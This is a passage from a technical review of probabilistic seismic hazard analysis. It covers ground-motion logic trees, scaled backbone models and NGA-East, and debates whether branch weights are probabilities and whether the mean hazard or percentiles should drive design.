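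This approach assumes that regions without recordings resemble the regions that have them, which are mostly in southern Europe. Weatherill and Cotton rejected that assumption for Finland, Sweden and the Baltic countries, where the crust is typically 45 to 55 km thick, compared with 30 to 40 km farther west. They built a separate backbone from models for the central and eastern United States, which has similar crust. Northeastern Europe has very few recordings of strong shaking to test that analogy.

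*Modelling seismic ground motion and its uncertainty in different tectonic contexts* (Weatherill, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team revised the tree before completing the 2020 model. Scientists from France, Portugal and Iceland had supplied criticism and additional recordings, and the team responded by recalibrating the branches or redrawing the regions in those countries, without having to choose a new set of models. The backbone equation's formula for how shaking grows with magnitude changes form at a certain magnitude, which its developers also lowered from 6.2 to 5.7.

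### Building a continuous range of models in NGA-East

NGA-East, a project for central and eastern North America, kept many models but did not weight the published equations directly. In *The NGA-East Ground Motion Characterization (GMC) Model*, Goulet, Al Atik and colleagues treat published equations as a few points in a continuous range of possible models. Some points may be nearly identical, and there may be gaps between others.

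The project first commissioned new models from ten groups of developers and evaluated them alongside ten older ones, rejecting all the older ones as outdated. The team used the selected models, called seeds, to calculate an average prediction for each magnitude and distance and to estimate how predictions vary together. A model that predicts strong shaking at 50 km, for example, usually predicts strong shaking at 60 km as well. The team then set the width of the distribution so that the uncertainty would be smallest where there were data, grow beyond them, and exceed the uncertainty for the western United States, where there are many more recordings. A computer drew many new models from this distribution and discarded the physically implausible ones.

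To see how these models relate to each other, the team used a Sammon's map, named after the author of a 1969 paper on displaying complex data. Each model becomes a list of the logarithms of its predictions for many combinations of magnitude and distance. The difference between two models is the ordinary distance between their lists. If one model gives twice the shaking of another in all of 100 combinations, the distance is ln 2 × √100, or 6.9. If it does so in only 25 and they agree in the rest, the distance is 3.5. The computer then places the models on a flat page so that the distances between points match the real distances as closely as possible. It does this by minimizing

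$$E = \frac{1}{\sum_{i<j} d^*_{ij}} \sum_{i<j} \frac{(d^*_{ij} - d_{ij})^2}{d^*_{ij}}$$

where *d\*_ij* is the real distance between models *i* and *j*, and *d_ij* is their distance on the page. Dividing by the real distance makes the map especially careful about models that are close together. Redundant models then show up as clusters and missing ones as empty areas, but the axes have no fixed meaning and some distances are always distorted.

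The team drew an ellipse on the map around the range it wanted to cover and divided it into 17 cells, each represented by one model. For shaking frequencies between 1 and 10 Hz, 80 percent of a cell's weight came from its share of the sampled models and 10 percent from each of two measures of how well its model fitted recordings. For example, a cell with 8 percent of the samples and weights of 0.12 and 0.15 from the two measures would get a final weight of 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.091. At other frequencies, the weight depended only on the cell's share of the samples.

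The result is 17 models for magnitudes from 4.0 to 8.2 and distances up to 1,500 km, printed as tables instead of equations. Goulet, Bozorgnia and colleagues (2021) write in *NGA-East Ground-Motion Characterization model part I* that the process is repeatable and relies less on expert opinion than earlier ones did. Other researchers can repeat it, but the team still chose the width of the distribution, a step it called critical in its own presentation. Most of each model's weight comes from counting computer-drawn samples from that distribution, so the weights depend mainly on the chosen width and only slightly on the recordings.

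New recordings can do little to reduce the uncertainty about large earthquakes. *Data driven adjustments for combined use of NGA-East hard rock ground motion* compares the 17 models with 16,272 recordings of 187 earthquakes up to April 2022. The largest had a magnitude of only about 5.8, but much of the hazard at low exceedance frequencies comes from far larger earthquakes.

### Objections to scaling one model

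Every branch of a simple backbone tree has the same mathematical form. If the equation has the wrong decay of shaking with distance, every scaled branch will have the same error. One remedy is to use several backbones. The study for Thyspunt, a proposed nuclear site in South Africa, scaled three equations, with four branches for stress drop. Adjusting source and path separately also helps, because a change in absorption alters how the prediction falls with distance, not just its overall level. Analysts can also vary the amount of scaling with magnitude and distance, but they then need evidence for each value.

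The scale factors also involve judgment. In its 2014 national model, the USGS added a higher and a lower copy of each western US model, with the factor

$$\exp\left(0.4\sqrt{n/N}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of earthquakes in a particular range of magnitude and distance, and *n* is the number in the range for large, nearby earthquakes. The factor is e^0.4, or about 1.5, in that range and e^0.2, or 1.22, in a range with four times as many earthquakes. The rule makes the branches wider where data are scarce, but Douglas calls the starting value of 50 percent "apparently arbitrary". A model based on one large, nearby earthquake would get the same extra uncertainty in that range as a model based on hundreds.

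Douglas's alternative is to calculate the width from two sources of error. The first is statistical error from fitting an equation to a limited number of recordings, which gives a σ_μ of about 0.1 where data are plentiful and nearly 0.3 at the edges of the poorest data sets. The second is how much well-recorded regions differ from each other, which indicates how unusual an unrecorded region might be. This approach, which the 2020 European tree applies, measures the width instead of guessing it, but someone must still judge whether the well-recorded regions are a fair sample. *Calibrating the backbone approach*, a later paper by Douglas, still describes calibration as one of the method's main challenges.

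The spread among published models can understate the uncertainty in ground motion. For Canada's building code, Atkinson and Adams chose a central model and set upper and lower branches to cover the range of published ones. In eastern Canada, this gave a smaller uncertainty for some earthquakes than in the west, where there are more recordings, so they widened the eastern branches by judgment.

Later data can show how wrong a model based on few recordings is. Researchers refitted a 1987 Italian equation, originally based on 95 recordings, using 235. The original had overestimated the median ground motion by less than 5 percent for nearby magnitude 4.5 earthquakes, but by more than 50 percent for magnitude 7 earthquakes at about 100 km.

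Sets of published models are not always too narrow, however. Douglas built a hypothetical 1981 logic tree for California from the three leading equations of the time, each with a weight of one-third, and compared it with recordings from the next 30 years. The tree's range of predictions was about right at the top and slightly too wide at the bottom. This supports the older practice of using published models for peak acceleration in a well-recorded region. The test had to assume that average shaking is the same in every region that supplied recordings, so it provides little evidence about places such as Britain.

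Branches that are too wide raise the mean, as the Swiss case suggested. With a hazard-curve slope of 2, Toro's formula gives a mean shaking 9 percent above the median if σ_μ is 0.3, and 28 percent above it if σ_μ is 0.5.

### Checking the spread for a British nuclear plant

The developers of Sizewell C, a new nuclear plant in England, still used published models, a practice that Boore and colleagues describe as "rapidly being abandoned" in site studies. *Methods for assessing the epistemic uncertainty captured in ground-motion models* (Aldama-Bustos, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) explains how the team chose five equations from a shortlist of 11. They adjusted each to the site with three possible values of kappa, which gave 15 branches. Recordings from Britain and its neighbors helped little in choosing the equations because most were of earthquakes below magnitude 5.3 and more than 100 km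 away. The study's reviewers were particularly worried about pinching, so the team checked the spread in five ways.

The team first plotted the percentiles of the predictions against distance and shaking period. Some percentile bands were narrower, such as those for magnitude 5 at a period of 0.2 seconds, but the team did not consider them narrow enough to reject the tree. A Sammon's map showed that the 15 branches covered the area occupied by all the shortlisted models, without clustering.

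The team also compared σ_μ with the values in other studies. It took 0.2 as a reasonable minimum, based on the western US models, because Britain has far fewer recordings than the western US. The NGA-East models suggested a maximum of about 0.4, or 0.5 above magnitude 7, because they cover a much larger and more varied region. σ_μ in the Sizewell C tree was generally above the minimum, except for slow shaking within 10 km of the earthquake and in a small area around magnitude 4.5 at 8 km.

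As a fourth check, the team built a British backbone model with three values of stress drop and three of kappa. Its 16th, 50th and 84th percentiles generally agreed well with those of the tree. However, the backbone started from the Chiou and Youngs equation and took its British stress drops from Rietbrock and Edwards, and both models were already in the tree. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the backbone and the tree were independent.

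The comparison also showed a possible weakness of backbone models. Most of the trees with several models had lower uncertainty at shaking periods of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, but the two trees that scaled a single equation by a constant amount did not. Aldama-Bustos and colleagues suggest that this dip may be real, which would mean that constant scaling overstates the uncertainty at those periods. The dip could also be another effect of developers sharing data.

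Finally, the team applied Toro's formula to the finished hazard curves to see whether the narrow bands affected the result. The estimated σ_μ was lowest at periods around 0.2 seconds but stayed above 0.2 throughout, because no single combination of magnitude and distance dominated the hazard. The σ_μ from the ground-motion branches alone could still be below 0.2, because the estimates include uncertainty from the source models that the formula cannot separate out.

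## Are branch weights probabilities?

Several of the six experts who weighted ground-motion models for the SHARE project asked what the weights meant. Specialists have argued about this in print since 2005, according to OpenQuake's manual. Engineers read the mean hazard, which is a weighted average, as the yearly chance of strong shaking, but this is correct only if the weights are probabilities too.

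The case against calling them probabilities runs as follows:

1. The mean hazard is an average over end branches, and the law of total probability is what makes that average a probability.
2. The law applies only to alternatives that are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so that exactly one of them holds.
3. Hazard models overlap, none of them is true, and the list of them is never complete.
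4. The weights are therefore not probabilities, and neither is the mean hazard.

In symbols, the law is

$$\Pr(E) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Pr(E \mid H_i)\,\Pr(H_i)$$

where *E* is the event that shaking passes the chosen level in a given year, *H_i* is the hypothesis that end branch *i* is the true one, and *N* is the number of end branches. Pr(*H_i*) is the branch's weight. In the six-branch example, the sum is 2.37 × 10⁻⁴.

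### Do the premises hold?

Averaging six numbers requires no law of probability, but a law is needed to justify multiplying the weights along each path and reading the result as a chance. If the weights were only grades, we could instead average the two grades on each path and rescale the results to sum to 1. The mean would then be 2.50 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 2.37 × 10⁻⁴, and no rule would favor either figure. So the first premise holds for anyone who wants the mean to be a probability.

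The second premise is mathematical. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, mention relaxed versions of the condition, but these need more cumbersome calculations and still have to cover every possible outcome.

The third premise combines three claims, and the one about overlap is the weakest. Some nodes plainly offer exclusive alternatives, such as Ellingwood's (2006) example of a fault that either can or cannot produce an earthquake above magnitude 7.5. Different values of one parameter also exclude each other. Zanetti and colleagues point out that it can be hard to tell from the equations whether two models overlap, but strictly speaking, two equations that predict 0.30 g and 0.31 g for the same earthquake cannot both be exactly right, so even near-copies exclude each other. Near-copies do share data and assumptions, and this affects how much weight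 the pair deserves.

The claim that no model is true is a more serious objection to treating the weights as probabilities. If the experts are sure that G1, G2 and G3 are all false, each has zero probability of being true, so the three probabilities cannot sum to 1. The same problem arises with parameter values. A team that gives a weight of 0.63 to a maximum magnitude of 7.0 is using 7.0 to stand for a range of values around it, and does not believe there is a 63 percent chance that the limit is exactly 7.0.

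Zanetti and colleagues distinguish two standards for a complete list. The strong standard, which they think suits parameters, requires the tree to include every possible value, and the weak standard, which they think suits models, requires it to include every model in the scientific literature that could plausibly apply. If a tree meets only the weak standard, its probabilities are conditional on the literature containing the right model. Adding models also makes it more likely that the tree counts the same idea twice.

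### What a weight could mean

The argument works only if a weight is the probability that a model is *true*. In most replies to it, the weight is the probability of something else.

A branch weight can be read as the degree of confidence that a model is correct, an interpretation Zanetti and colleagues trace to SSHAC's 1997 report. This reading lets the law apply directly and works at a node like Ellingwood's, but it fails for equations known to be approximations.

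Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, treats a branch weight as the probability that a model is the best of those considered. He accepts that models are never true but argues that some are better than others. Exactly one branch must be the best, so the weights obey the rules of probability even though no model is true. Musson adds that analysts may have uncertainty they cannot express, so a new model can widen the tree by letting them express doubts they already had, without any increase in ignorance.

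Scherbaum and Kuehn (2011) define a branch weight as a degree of belief, expressed in probability theory, that the model "is the one that should be used". Summing to one is not enough, as they say in the paper's title. An analyst can rescale any set of scores to sum to 1, but that does not make the scores degrees of belief. Which model should be used also depends on the purpose. A team might think that a cautious model should be used for a reactor even though another model fits the recordings better, and its weights would then contain a safety margin that readers could not see.

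**On a more modest view, a weight expresses a model's merit relative to the others.** Abrahamson and Bommer took this view in the 2005 paper that helped start the debate. An analyst can judge one model better supported than another without believing that either is true or that only one can be best. People often assign weights this way, whatever they call them. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) adapts the seismic method to estimate how often the frequency of an electricity grid will stray too far from normal. It gives a physics-based model a weight of 0.60 because the model represents the relevant physics directly, and keeps a simpler one at 0.40 as an independent check. These are reasons to give both models weight, but they do not show that the simpler one has a 40 percent chance of being right. The study still uses both numbers as ordinary logic-tree weights.

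**The branch represents part of a continuous range.** This reading follows from Bommer's 2012 paper, *Challenges of Building Logic Trees for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, which requires a tree to represent a continuous distribution. A branch's weight is then its share of that distribution, as in the three-point rules and the scaled backbone models. The probability applies to that part of the range, so nobody has to believe that the exact value on the branch is correct.

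Marzocchi and colleagues object that the logic tree uses the arithmetic of event trees, whose branches, unlike rival models, are chance outcomes. They treat the end branches as a sample of what informed experts might conclude, from which they estimate the full distribution of those conclusions. On this view, a weight has no specific probabilistic meaning. It combines confidence in a model with an adjustment for the model's similarity to others, and the only requirement is that the sample be unbiased.

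They fit a beta distribution, which is confined between 0 and 1, by matching the weighted mean and variance of the branches:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}$$

For the six-branch example, α is about 0.95 and β about 4,000. The mean stays at 2.37 × 10⁻⁴, but about 13 percent of the probability now lies below the lowest branch and 4 percent above the highest, where the original tree has none.

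A gap between branches can mean different things under these readings. Marzocchi and colleagues examined 7,200 results for two Californian cities from a logic tree in the state's 2014 earthquake forecast. A beta distribution fitted the results for Los Angeles well, but the results for Redding fell into two separate groups. If one of the 7,200 branches must be true, the true hazard cannot lie between the groups. But if the branches are a sample, the gap may exist only because the modelers explored two extremes, and the analyst has to decide whether to fill it. Marzocchi and colleagues acknowledge that this decision is subjective, but consider it less so than taking the percentiles of the branches at face value.

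Motaghed, Eftekhari and colleagues (2023), in *Logic tree branches’ weights in the probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*, ask which kind of probability a weight could be. They reject the classical definition, which divides probability among equally possible cases, and the frequency definition, which needs repeated trials. They propose combining inter-subjective probability (a degree of belief shared by a group of experts) with propensity (a physical tendency to produce a result). For a site in Tehran, different ways of selecting and weighting ground-motion models changed the calculated shaking by up to 50 percent over the periods that matter for common buildings. That is well above the 3 to 15 percent in the SHARE tests, but the Tehran comparison changed the models as well as the weights, so it does not isolate the effect of the weights.

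### A model that is best for one purpose and worst for another

Suppose model A is within 5 percent of the recordings for rapid shaking but 60 percent off for slow swaying, while model B is 30 percent off for both. A would be the best model for designing a stiff building, but B would be better for a tall, flexible one. Musson's claim that exactly one model is best therefore holds only once someone has specified what the model should be best at.

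A team can get around this by weighting the models separately for each period, for example by giving A a weight of 0.9 for rapid shaking and 0.1 for slow swaying. These weights can be probabilities that A is the best model, or the one to use, at each period, but they cannot both be probabilities that A is true, because a true model would be right at every period. With separate weights, however, no single branch describes the shaking at all periods together, and an engineer needs that description for a plant that contains both stiff and flexible equipment.

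Even at one period, a model may do well for moderate earthquakes nearby and badly for large ones far away. Which of these matters depends on the site and the level of shaking. Bommer and Scherbaum remarked that experts do not really know which magnitudes and distances they are weighting until they see how each contributes to the hazard. So experts who weight models before the feedback workshop may not yet know which earthquakes their weights should reflect.

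### A truth that is not on the list

Musson's weights still sum to 1 if every listed model is wrong, because one of them can still be the best. But to use these weights in the law of total probability, we need the chance of strong shaking *given that G3 is the best model*, which may differ from the chance that G3 predicts.

In the six-branch example, G1, G2 and G3 multiply the source models' frequencies by 0.3, 1 and 4. On a logarithmic scale, G3 is the closest of the three to any true multiplier above 2. If the experts think that true multipliers above 2 would average 5, the mean hazard should be 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ × (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 5), or 2.79 × 10⁻⁴, which is 18 percent higher than the tree's figure. Musson's reading therefore gives a correct mean only if each branch's value also represents the whole range of multipliers closest to it, as Bommer's paper requires.

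The team could instead reserve some weight for "none of these", but it would then need a hazard curve for a model that nobody has described. If the experts reserve 0.1 and think that this model's frequency could be anywhere from 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 30 × 10⁻⁴, the mean could be anywhere from 2.16 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.13 × 10⁻⁴.

Statisticians face the same problem when they use data to update the probabilities of rival models. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) adopts nearly the same reading as Musson, in which the probability refers to the most useful model in the family being considered. It warns that a probability close to 1 may mean only that a model is "less useless than the rest". According to *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022), if the true model is not on the list, the probability of the listed model closest to it tends toward 1 as data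 accumulate.

Bayesian updating can also settle on a model that is no better than its rivals. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses an example with two models, which give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the event is a fair coin landing heads, so the models are equally wrong, and they start with equal probability. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.8 model by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in its favor are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, occurs 37 percent of the time.

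A team that updated its weights with hundreds of small earthquakes could become almost certain of one ground-motion model even if all the candidate models are wrong about large earthquakes. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) notes that a false model can affect the conclusions profoundly or not at all, and recommends checking the model against data in ways that do not rely on the updating.

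### The copy test

Adding a near-copy of G1 lowered the mean hazard when G1, G2 and G3 had equal weights. Suppose another group instead publishes a duplicate of G3, fitted to the same recordings. The effect on the mean, initially 2.47 × 10⁻⁴, depends on what the weights represent.

| Meaning of a weight | New weights on G1, G2, G3 and the duplicate | Mean (10⁻⁴ per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being true, the best, or the one to use | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2.47 |
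| Share of a continuous range | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2.47 |
| Draw from a wider distribution, with allowance for similarity | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2.47 |
| Draw from a wider distribution, without that allowance | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3.26 |
| Grade of relative merit | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3.26 |

The duplicate is as good as G3, so it gets the same grade, and rescaling the four grades raises the mean by 32 percent. Reporting percentiles instead would not help, because the median doubles from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and the 85th percentile doubles from 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.0 × 10⁻⁴.

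An expert who treats the weights as probabilities has a reason not to count G3 twice. The duplicate cannot make it more likely that the answer lies near G3, so the two must share G3's weight of 1/3. If the second group had used new recordings and independently reached the same equation, that would be evidence for G3, and the pair should get more than 1/3. Probabilities can reflect this difference, whereas merit grades give the same result in both cases.

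Exact duplicates break one of Musson's conditions because neither is better than the other, but the analyst can merge them. Real models are harder to handle because they share only some recordings and assumptions, so the experts have to judge how much of the second model is new. Marzocchi and colleagues require the weights to allow for such similarity. They warn that the distribution will otherwise be biased and could fail a formal test against observations, though most sites lack the data for such a test.

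### Why experts fail the test even when they mean probabilities

People tend to spread their belief evenly over the options they are given, which psychologists call partition dependence. Runge and Scherbaum (2012), in *The Quantification of Consistent Subjective Logic Tree Branch Weights for PSHA*, cite work by Fox and Clemen for the effect and describe it for logic trees. Experts start with equal weights on all the branches and then adjust them, so each branch gets less weight when there are more branches.

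Suppose the experts give G1, G2 and G3 weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If a duplicate of G3 is then added, the correct weights are 0.3, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.15. If the experts instead start from 1/4 on each model and adjust only halfway to the correct weights, they give 0.275, 0.325, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean then rises 19 percent, from 2.37 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.81 × 10⁻⁴, even though the experts believe they are stating probabilities and have noticed that two models are alike.

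Runge and Scherbaum describe a similar problem that arises when a team scores each model on a numerical scale and then rescales the scores into weights. The hazard may look robust when it is not. For example, scores of 7, 8 and 6 out of 10 become weights of 0.33, 0.38 and 0.29. If the team raises the last score to 8, that weight rises only to 0.35. A sensitivity test would show little change in the hazard, partly because rescaling keeps the weights close to equal.

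### Methods for eliciting consistent weights

Asking experts to choose between bets makes the question more definite. Runge, Scherbaum and Riggelsen, in *Quantification of Expert Knowledge for PSHA Using Graphical Tools*, base their method on a betting game from de Finetti, who defined probability by the bets a person would accept. The expert chooses between winning a hundred dollars if some event happens and winning the same amount if a fair die shows a six. An expert who prefers the die must think the event has a probability below 1/6.

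To weight the models in a logic tree, the expert imagines that someone will reveal tomorrow which model should be used. The expert then chooses between betting on, say, model 3 and drawing from an urn with a known share of winning balls. If the expert has no preference when 30 balls in 100 win, model 3 gets a weight of 0.3. A second urn on the screen shows how much weight the expert has already given to the other models.

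This question assumes that only one model can win, so an expert who bets on both G3 and its duplicate has to split the stake. But no one will ever reveal the winner, so the bet can never pay out and the expert has less reason to be careful. The bet also assumes that the winning model is on the list.

A second tool by the same group lets experts record how sure they are of their weights. They set the weights on a pie chart and their precision on a slider, and the program draws many possible sets of weights around the chosen ones. In the six-branch example, the experts might be unsure of each ground-motion weight by about 0.1 in either direction. Drawing the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution for shares that sum to 1, then gives a mean hazard that varies by about 20 percent from one set to the next. The average over all the sets is still 2.37 × 10⁻⁴. So the slider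 doesn't help someone who wants only the mean, but it shows how much the mean depends on weights the experts are unsure of.

In Runge and Scherbaum's later method, the expert gives relative weights for a few models at a time, and a program picks the next group that should be most informative. The program then calculates the set of weights that best fits all the answers. Contradictions between answers show how reliable the weights are. For example, the answers conflict if an expert rates G2 above G1 by 4 to 3 but rates G3 equal to both. A compromise based on geometric means then gives G1, G2 and G3 weights of 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33.

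Small groups should reduce partition dependence, since the expert never faces a long list. But the method can still fail the copy test. If all the models are equally good, an expert who compares the duplicate with G1 alone, and then with G2 alone, will rate it equal to each. These answers are perfectly consistent, and the program will give all four models a weight of 1/4. To avoid this, the expert has to remember that G3 is also on the list, and small groups make that easier to forget.

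Runge and colleagues listed correlation between models as an unsolved problem in their tools. They also had not yet tried the tools with experts in practice or worked out how to combine the experts' weights with data. These methods can make a set of weights obey the rules of probability, but the quality of the weights still depends on what the experts know.

### The regulator's position

The 2018 NRC guide does not take a position on whether branch weights are probabilities. The experts state their relative confidence in each branch, and the weights are "subsequently treated as probabilities when the mean hazard is used". Two sentences later, the guide calls the result for each hazard curve its "weight or probability", as if the terms were interchangeable.

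An expert who follows the guide could reasonably assign grades of merit, and the copy test shows what happens if the analyst then treats them as probabilities. Elsewhere, the guide reduces this danger by describing a tree's purpose as representing the possible distributions of earthquake rates and ground motions. Bommer, who co-wrote the guide, took a similar view in 2012. A team that checks its tree against a target distribution will notice that a duplicate has shifted the tree's distribution.

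The best defense of treating the weights as probabilities rests on the National Academies' view that all or most of the uncertainty in a hazard study is epistemic. On this view, the weight of 0.4 on S2 is the same kind of quantity as the 4.3 percent chance that an earthquake on Fault A will exceed 1 g. Anyone who objects that a weight is only a belief would have to make the same objection to much of the hazard integral. This defense answers the complaint that weights are subjective, but not the complaint that the list of models is incomplete, because the ground-motion scatter covers every possible level of shaking while the list does not cover every possible model.

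### What each side would have to do

If the weights are probabilities, the mean hazard is the team's probability of strong shaking, and designing for 1 in 10,000 per year means designing for shaking that the team gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year. To justify this reading, teams would have to tell experts exactly what a weight is the probability of, merge or discount similar models, and choose branch values that represent the values near them. Reviewers could ask an expert to weight the same models in two groupings and reject weights that changed with the grouping. As new recordings arrived, the team would have to update the weights by the rules of probability instead of voting again.

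If the weights are not probabilities, the mean hazard is a convention. A regulator could still use it to compare plants, as long as every study followed the same procedure, but could not claim that meeting the NRC's target keeps the frequency of significant damage below 1 in 100,000 per year. Marzocchi and colleagues would report the whole distribution instead of presenting the mean alone as the true hazard. They add that analysts would no longer need to limit the number of branches or preserve the tree's structure in later calculations of damage. An analyst with 7,200 hazard curves and 100 models of how buildings fail could draw 1,000 random pairs instead of calculating all 720,000, which would cut the computing time by a factor of 720.

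Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, would go further and drop precise weights, arguing that experts who lack the evidence for a precise frequency of strong earthquakes also lack it for a precise weight. In the six-branch example, moving only 0.05 of the weight from G1 to G3 raises the mean by 11 percent, yet few experts could defend choosing 0.30 over 0.35.

Zanetti would instead ask experts to rank ranges of frequencies by how confident they are that the true value lies inside, in words such as "high" and "medium". The example is Italy's new national hazard model, which combines 11 models of earthquake rates into a weighted average of about 5.7 earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 per year. The two models the experts favored most give about 4.75 and 6.1, with weights of 0.219 and 0.224. Zanetti would report a separate range around each of these two figures, because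 the experts believe one model or the other and not a value in between.

That conclusion seems too strong. Both estimates are uncertain, so a true rate of 5.4 would not be surprising, and the gap may be no more real than the one at Redding. Ranges also leave the engineer without a single number. Zanetti responds that the stakes should determine how much confidence a decision needs. For a nuclear plant, that probably means using a wide range and designing for its upper end. If the experts in the six-branch example had high confidence only that the frequency lay between 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ and 8.0 × 10⁻⁴, a cautious regulator would design for 8.0 × 10⁻⁴, more than three times the mean.

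## Mean hazard or percentiles as the result

A logic tree produces a family of hazard curves, but a reactor building needs a single design. In 2005, researchers took different positions on which result engineers should use, in three short papers in *Earthquake Spectra*. Abrahamson and Bommer preferred percentiles. McGuire, Cornell and Toro, in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, and Musson, in *Against Fractiles*, defended the mean.

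In the six-branch example, the median, mean and 85th percentile hazards are 1.0, 2.37 and 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ per year. If the hazard curves have a slope of 2.5 on logarithmic axes, the shaking with a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of being exceeded is 0.30 g using the median, 0.42 g using the mean and 0.52 g using the 85th percentile.

### The case for the mean

Suppose each exceedance costs an amount *C*, and end branch *i* has weight *W_i* and frequency λ_i. The expected loss per year is

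$$E[\text{loss}] = \sum_i W_i\,(C\lambda_i) = C\sum_i W_i\lambda_i = C\,\bar{\lambda}$$

where λ̄ is the mean hazard. The spread of the branches has dropped out. A site with a known frequency of 2.37 × 10⁻⁴ and a site with the six uncertain branches have the same expected loss, so the owner of either should pay the same amount for protection. If an exceedance would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $2.37 million per year, and strengthening that prevents it for $1.5 million per year is worth buying. An owner who used the median would put the loss at $1.0 million and turn the work down.

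The derivation assumes that the weights are probabilities and that the loss is proportional to the frequency. McGuire and colleagues argue that the mean is always preferable if a decision needs a single figure, because it fits modern interpretations of probability and the precedents of safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. Musson went further, and Marzocchi and colleagues summarize this side of the debate as the view that the mean hazard is the hazard and that percentiles discard the probability.

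The National Academies stressed another advantage of the mean in their 1997 review. Moving an uncertainty from the logic tree into the hazard integral changes the percentiles but not the mean, as the table shows for the six-branch tree.

| Uncertainty left in the tree | Mean (10⁻⁴ per year) | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and ground-motion models | 2.37 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Source models only | 2.37 | 1.69 | 3.38 |
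| None | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |

The experts know the same amount in all three rows. The Academies concluded that a decision based on percentiles depends on an essentially arbitrary choice of how much uncertainty to call epistemic.

### The case for percentiles

Abrahamson and Bommer object to the mean mainly because a few extreme branches can control it when the shaking is rare. In the six-branch example, the two branches with G3 have 30 percent of the weight and contribute 71 percent of the mean. If the experts cut G3's weight from 0.3 to 0.1 and add the difference to G2's, the mean falls by about 35 percent, from 2.37 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.53 × 10⁻⁴, but the median stays at 1.0 × 10⁻⁴.

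*Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) describes Cornell's 1992 comparison of two American studies from the 1980s, Livermore and EPRI. Their medians at the same site were broadly similar, but Livermore's range was wider, so its mean was significantly higher. Cornell suggested estimating the mean for a poorly constrained study by multiplying its median by a mean-to-median ratio taken from better studies. In 2005 he co-wrote the case for the mean, so at least one of its defenders knew how unstable it could be.

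The stability argument is stronger for the median than for percentiles in general. The same change to G3's weight halves the 85th percentile, from 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, a bigger drop than the mean's. The drop is partly an artifact of having only six branches, but high percentiles do depend on the weights of high-hazard branches.

A percentile can also be stable for a bad reason. If new evidence showed that the frequency on the highest branch was 80 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 8 × 10⁻⁴, the mean would rise to 11.0 × 10⁻⁴, while the median and the 85th percentile would stay the same. A reader who believes the branch deserves its 12 percent weight should want the result to change, but one who thinks the experts assigned that weight out of politeness should not, because in that reader's view the weight is the problem.

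The second argument for percentiles is that they let a regulator choose a level of confidence. *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity* (Bommer, 2022) separates the regulator's choice of a target frequency, such as 1 in 10,000 per year, from the later choice of how confident to be that the plant meets it. A design based on the 85th percentile has a stated confidence of 85 percent, whereas the confidence of a design based on the mean depends on where the mean falls in the distribution, and is 70 percent in the six-branch example.

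The percentile at which the mean falls varies with the level of shaking. If the frequency has a lognormal distribution, the mean lies at percentile Φ(*s*/2), where *s* is the standard deviation of the frequency's natural logarithm. This is roughly the slope of the hazard curve times σ_μ, the spread in the shaking. With a σ_μ of 0.4, the mean is at the 62nd percentile where the slope is 1.5 and at the 76th where it is 3.5. Hazard curves usually get steeper as shaking gets rarer, so the mean moves to higher percentiles. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas describe this pattern in real studies, where the mean is close to the median at short return periods and can reach the 84th percentile at long ones.

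They compared thirty site studies, nearly all for nuclear facilities. In most, the mean shaking was about 1.2 times the median. With a slope of 2.5, that corresponds to a mean frequency about 1.6 times the median. At the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, the ratio rose sharply with return period, although the width of the distribution hardly changed. They concluded that the ratio is a poor measure of uncertainty because outlying branches affect it so strongly. This supports Abrahamson and Bommer's complaint.

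There is also more than one way to calculate the mean. Standard practice averages the frequencies at each level of shaking, which is also what the expected-loss derivation requires. Bommer points out that an engineer who starts from a target frequency could instead average the levels of shaking at that frequency. In the six-branch example, this gives 0.37 g instead of 0.42 g. Percentiles are the same either way.

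### One unknown coin or a new coin each time

Marzocchi and colleagues trace the disagreement to two different meanings of an average. In their example, Tim has two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and Tom has three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. Someone picks one of the boys at random, and the boy picks one of his own coins at random. Each of Tim's coins therefore has a weight of 1/4 and each of Tom's has a weight of 1/6. The weighted average is

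$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.4 + 0.3) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.7 + 0.7 + 0.8) = 0.54$$

If the random choice happens again before every toss, the long-run share of heads will be 0.54. But if the choice happens only once, out of sight, and the same boy then tosses the same coin forever, the share will be 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the coin, and cannot be 0.54.

A seismic site is like the second case, because whichever models are right this year will also be right next year. Marzocchi and colleagues conclude that the mean hazard is not the true hazard, since it will almost never match the branch that should be used. They also say that the mean is no more justified as a single summary than the median or the mode.

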